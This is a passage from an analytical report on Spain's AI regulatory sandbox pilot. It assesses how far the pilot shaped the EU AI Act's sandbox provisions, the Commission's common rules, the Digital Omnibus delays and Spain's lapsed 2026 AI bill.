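The decree protected the participants' business plans, trade secrets and internal procedures, as well as the information they supplied for the self-assessment. SEDIA could use this material in guides and conclusions only if it fully anonymized it and respected the companies' commercial interests. It needed a company's consent to present that company's practice as an example. The draft guides were also confidential, and the public version of the checklist manual still has a confidentiality notice on its cover.

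CECU had argued for more public access than this. It wanted civil society to take part at several points during the tests and people to have a right to an explanation of decisions that affected them. It also wanted a reasonable deadline for publishing the guides and more than a single public notice at the end. The final decree let SEDIA decide when to publish the guides and required only a public notice to close the pilot.

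The decree's second additional provision does, however, require SEDIA to publish a report on its website with conclusions on how the sandbox went, good practices and recommendations. The decree set no deadline. According to the January 2025 slides, this report was to come in addition to the updated guides, so the guides alone do not fulfil the obligation.

The closing announcement of the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital mentions the published guides and plans to spread good practices, but not a conclusions report. The confidentiality rules would not prevent one, since they expressly allow anonymous information in such documents. Real anonymity would be difficult, though, because the twelve systems are publicly known and each sector had only a few. SEDIA could still publish totals, such as how many gaps providers found under each requirement and how many they closed.

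## How far the pilot shaped the EU's sandbox rules

The pilot's test results came too late to shape the sandbox articles in the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already contained such articles, and the EU adopted the final text in June 2024, ten months before SEDIA chose the first participants. Spain could still have influenced the EU's rules by negotiating the Act, contributing to the Commission's later rules and guidelines, or informing technical standards. There is little evidence that it did, and most of that evidence comes from the Spanish government.

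### Spain's part in the negotiations

Spain held the presidency of the Council in the second half of 2023. When negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act that December, the pilot had no participants and its decree was one month old. In *El sandbox regulatorio en España para la implementación del Reglamento Europeo*, written before the presidency, the legal scholar Wilma Arellano Toledo had expected the government to draw on its experience with the sandbox to press for the Act's approval.

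Spanish officials had some experience to draw on, having drafted rules on admission, liability and confidentiality and received comments from the competition and data protection authorities. Spain also held the Council presidency, so it negotiated with the Parliament on behalf of all the member states' governments. When the pilot closed, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital claimed that Spain had given the Act a decisive push in those months, but it did not name any sandbox provision that came from the pilot.

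The pilot probably wasn't the source of the most important provision, the duty of every member state to have a sandbox. The Commission's proposal left sandboxes optional, and so did the Council position of November 2022, which the Spanish decree used as its reference text. In June 2023 the Parliament asked for them to be mandatory, and the final Act makes them so. Spain's preparations may have made the duty look more feasible to other governments, but this is speculation. Similarities between the decree and the Act are weak evidence of Spanish influence, because both drew on the Council's draft.

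### What Articles 57 to 59 provide

Under Article 57, each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act originally required. Member states can share one. Providers use the sandbox to develop, train, test or validate an innovative system for a limited time before its release, following a plan they agree with the authority. The authority helps them identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights. It can stop the tests if there is no effective way to reduce a significant risk.

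At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. On request, it also gives the provider written proof of what the provider successfully completed. The provider can use both documents in its conformity assessment, and the bodies that check products must take them into account in the provider's favour, to speed up the procedure within reason. The exit report is not an approval. An outside body checking a medical device could rely on tests from the sandbox instead of asking for new ones and still refuse the certificate.

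Participants remain liable for damage they cause to others. But if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, they cannot be fined for infringing the AI Act. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance.

Article 58 tells the Commission to write common rules for all these sandboxes. According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the rules must ensure that:

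- selection criteria are transparent and fair, and applicants get a decision within three months
- access is broad and keeps up with demand
- small firms take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs
- participation has the same legal effects throughout the EU

Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop certain systems that serve a substantial public interest, in fields such as public safety, health, energy and transport. For example, a developer could train a system on old recordings of emergency calls if anonymised or synthetic data would not be good enough. The data must stay in a separate, protected environment, and the developer must delete them at the end. The work must not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data it uses.

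### The pilot compared with the Act

The working procedure of the Spanish pilot resembles an Article 57 sandbox, but its legal effects are quite different.

| Point | Spanish pilot | Sandbox under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Adaptation plan agreed with SEDIA | Sandbox plan agreed with the authority |
| Stage of the system | Advanced prototype, or product already on the market | Before release |
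| Type of system | High-risk only | Any innovative AI system |
| Admission | One call with twelve places, for providers with a base in Spain or a link to a company there | Open to any provider that meets fair criteria, with capacity that follows demand |
| Final documents | Certificate and report on results, with no effect outside the pilot | Exit report and written proof, which count in the conformity assessment |
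| Fines | No protection | No fines under the Act for participants who follow the plan and guidance in good faith |
| Personal data | Ordinary data protection law | Reuse allowed for some public-interest systems |
| Data protection authority | SEDIA could invite it as an observer | Must take part if the system processes personal data |

Spain came close to the Act's standard on timing. The call closed on 30 January 2025, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study of how member states are preparing. SEDIA made its final decision on 24 April, less than three months later. Capacity was a bigger problem, since nine systems met every minimum requirement but did not get a place.

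The missing legal benefits were not really Spain's fault. Protection from fines would have been of little use before the high-risk requirements applied, and Spain could not have created an exception to EU data protection law by decree.

The pilot does not count as Spain's Article 57 sandbox. It closed more than a year before the Article 57 deadline, and the government did not treat it as that sandbox. The AI bill of May 2026 would have repealed the pilot's decree because Spain had to create a new sandbox, according to the explanatory text published by the Congreso de los Diputados. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* discusses Spain under the heading of a sandbox "up and running". That was accurate in September 2025, when participants were at work, but it does not mean that Spain had met its Article 57 obligation.

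### The Commission's common rules

In late 2025, the Commission drafted the common rules that Article 58 requires (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation*, 2025). It invited comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The EDPS (2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, sent formal comments in March. On 1 April, the European Parliamentary Research Service reported that the Commission had not yet adopted the rules (*AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026).

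The draft gives small firms priority and free access, and lets authorities recover costs from larger companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*. The Act already requires free access for small firms, so the fact that the Spanish call also favoured them does not show that the Commission copied Spain.

Spain could share its experience through the AI Board, where every member state has a seat. The Board's sub-group on sandboxes helps the Commission develop these rules, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Spain was one of the few countries that could tell the sub-group about actual work with companies. Its officials probably did, but no particular rule in the draft is known to come from them.

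### AESIA's claim about the European guidelines

The most specific claim of influence comes from AESIA, which says on its website that the guides "will provide a basis for the Commission's working group" that is developing European guidelines.

The claim is plausible. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements in practice, which the Spanish guides also cover. The Commission's AI Office followed the pilot, and a working group would naturally start from existing detailed material. But AESIA published the guides and has an interest in their success. Its statement is about the future, and the Commission has not committed to using the guides. AESIA also notes on the same page that they do not prejudge the Commission's work.

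The European guidelines can be compared with Spain's once they are published. General similarities, such as advice to document tests or record errors, would be weak evidence of the pilot's influence, because such advice could come from ordinary software practice. It would be much stronger evidence if the Commission adopted the eight-level scale from the Spanish checklists or broke an article down into the same measures.

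In December 2025, Spain's Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública said that the EU's report on its Digital Decade, a programme of digital targets for 2030, had recognised the pilot as pioneering, and that the pilot was serving as an international example of best practice. The AI Office's representative at the closing event also praised the pilot. The Commission evidently knew the pilot and thought well of it, but this doesn't show that the pilot changed any of the EU's rules.

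### Technical standards

The evidence that the pilot influenced standards is even weaker. According to Arellano Toledo, the government planned to work with the European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. But when the ministry announced the guides and the end of the pilot, it did not name any standard that had used the results.

If anything, the standards will probably influence AESIA's guides more than the guides influence the standards, since AESIA plans to revise the guides as the standards appear. But the standards are late, so SEDIA could still contribute to them. The people drafting them would probably learn more from the unpublished detailed results, such as which measures failed and how providers tested for bias, than from the finished guides.

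### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postpones the high-risk requirements, mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
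|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under EU product law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives other companies more time to use the Spanish guides. It also makes it more likely that the standards will be ready before the requirements apply, which would make the guides less necessary. AESIA also needs to revise parts of the guides. For example, small and medium-sized firms will be able to submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission has yet to produce.

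Some of the pilot's participants may never have to make their current products meet the requirements. Systems that are on the market before the new dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. This deadline could apply to the tool for Galicia's 112 emergency centre, if it is high-risk.

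The Omnibus also makes the status of the Airbus assistant more doubtful. A system used only for user assistance unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, but one whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. The assistant's status depends on what its instructions cover. The Omnibus has moved machinery to a different part of the Act's product list. The Commission will instead add equivalent requirements to the rules under the EU's machinery regulation, and these will apply by 2 August 2028.

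For sandboxes, the main changes besides the new deadline are these:

- The AI Office may set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises itself.
- The sandbox plan must include the plan for any testing in real-world conditions.
- The Commission's common rules must also cover governance, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination at national and EU level.

The Commission raised the idea of a pan-European sandbox when it presented the Spanish pilot in 2022. The version in the Omnibus is much narrower. It covers mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Airbus assistant would not qualify on the first ground, because it runs on Google's model. The recitals that explain the sandbox changes mention cooperation, consistency and simpler procedures,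 but not Spain.

Companies can now also test more kinds of high-risk products in real-world conditions without joining a sandbox. This could make sandboxes less attractive to firms that mainly want to test a product and need little legal advice.

### The case for and against the Spanish model

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* identifies three challenges for the new sandboxes: ensuring that authorities have enough capacity, coordinating between authorities, and attracting providers. Spain's record varies across these three challenges.

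Coordination is the best argument for the Spanish model. Companies dealt with one office that could call in other authorities, which is simpler than approaching each regulator separately. The study is not quite right, however, to present AESIA as a single, powerful supervisor with its own sandbox, an arrangement that should make compliance easier for businesses. SEDIA ran the pilot, and the 2026 bill would have divided supervision among several authorities. The study also includes the medicines agency among the participating authorities. The ministry did not name that agency in December 2025, although its list may have been incomplete.

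The pilot was also a useful way for regulators to learn. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a separate study of how sandboxes should assess systems, calls for careful testing where the AI Act applies alongside sector legislation. The Spanish pilot included medical devices, credit scoring and biometrics, so SEDIA could compare how the same requirement works in very different products.

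The main objection is based on the same study, which describes sandboxes as places where providers assess and validate innovative systems under supervision before release. The Spanish pilot was closer to a consultancy programme. An authority that copied it would learn a lot about how companies document their systems, but less about how to measure whether the systems work.

Capacity is another weakness. SEDIA spent over a year on twelve systems, and a permanent sandbox that has to keep up with demand could not easily give every participant that much attention. The pilot attracted 44 applications although it offered no legal benefit, so companies evidently valued the advice, the publicity or both. Until December 2027, an Article 57 sandbox will not offer providers of Annex III systems much more protection than the pilot did, because authorities cannot fine them for failing to meet requirements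 that do not yet apply.

The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that national authorities will have unequal resources and that providers might choose the least strict sandbox. Providers had little reason to do this during the Spanish pilot, because its certificate had no effect in other countries. Exit reports under the Act will count throughout the EU, so a lenient authority could attract companies from abroad.

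The Spanish approach is therefore a good way to write guidance for a new law, but a weaker template for a permanent sandbox.

### The AI bill and the next Spanish sandbox

The pilot's clearest link to later legislation is with Spain's own AI bill. When the government approved the bill on 26 May 2026, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública presented its sandbox rules as a continuation of the "satisfactory" experience with the pilot. The bill mentions the pilot's decree only as background and to repeal it, and takes most of its sandbox rules from the AI Act.

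Article 11 of the bill would have made AESIA responsible for the compulsory national sandbox. Other supervisors could have opened additional ones in their own fields, such as the Bank of Spain for credit scoring by the banks it supervises and the data protection agency for many biometric systems. The government wanted only supervisors to run sandboxes so that each authority's advice would match how it later enforced the law.

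Each authority would have had to publish annual reports and show that it had enough resources. Sector policymakers and, where appropriate, the relevant fundamental-rights authorities would have helped coordinate the sandbox. The annual reports would have improved on the pilot's single conclusions report, which has no deadline.

On 8 June, the governing body of the Congress sent the bill to the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, with a deadline of 30 June for amendments. The bill lapsed when parliament was dissolved in October.

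AESIA's next call is now uncertain. At the closing event in June, the agency had announced new calls under the bill but gave no dates. The AI Act still requires Spain to have a sandbox, so the next government will need another legal basis for it. A new decree might be faster than a new bill, since the pilot's decree relied on the 2022 start-up law. But SEDIA opened its first call for applications thirteen months after that decree, and in December 2026 Spain has only eight months left before the deadline.
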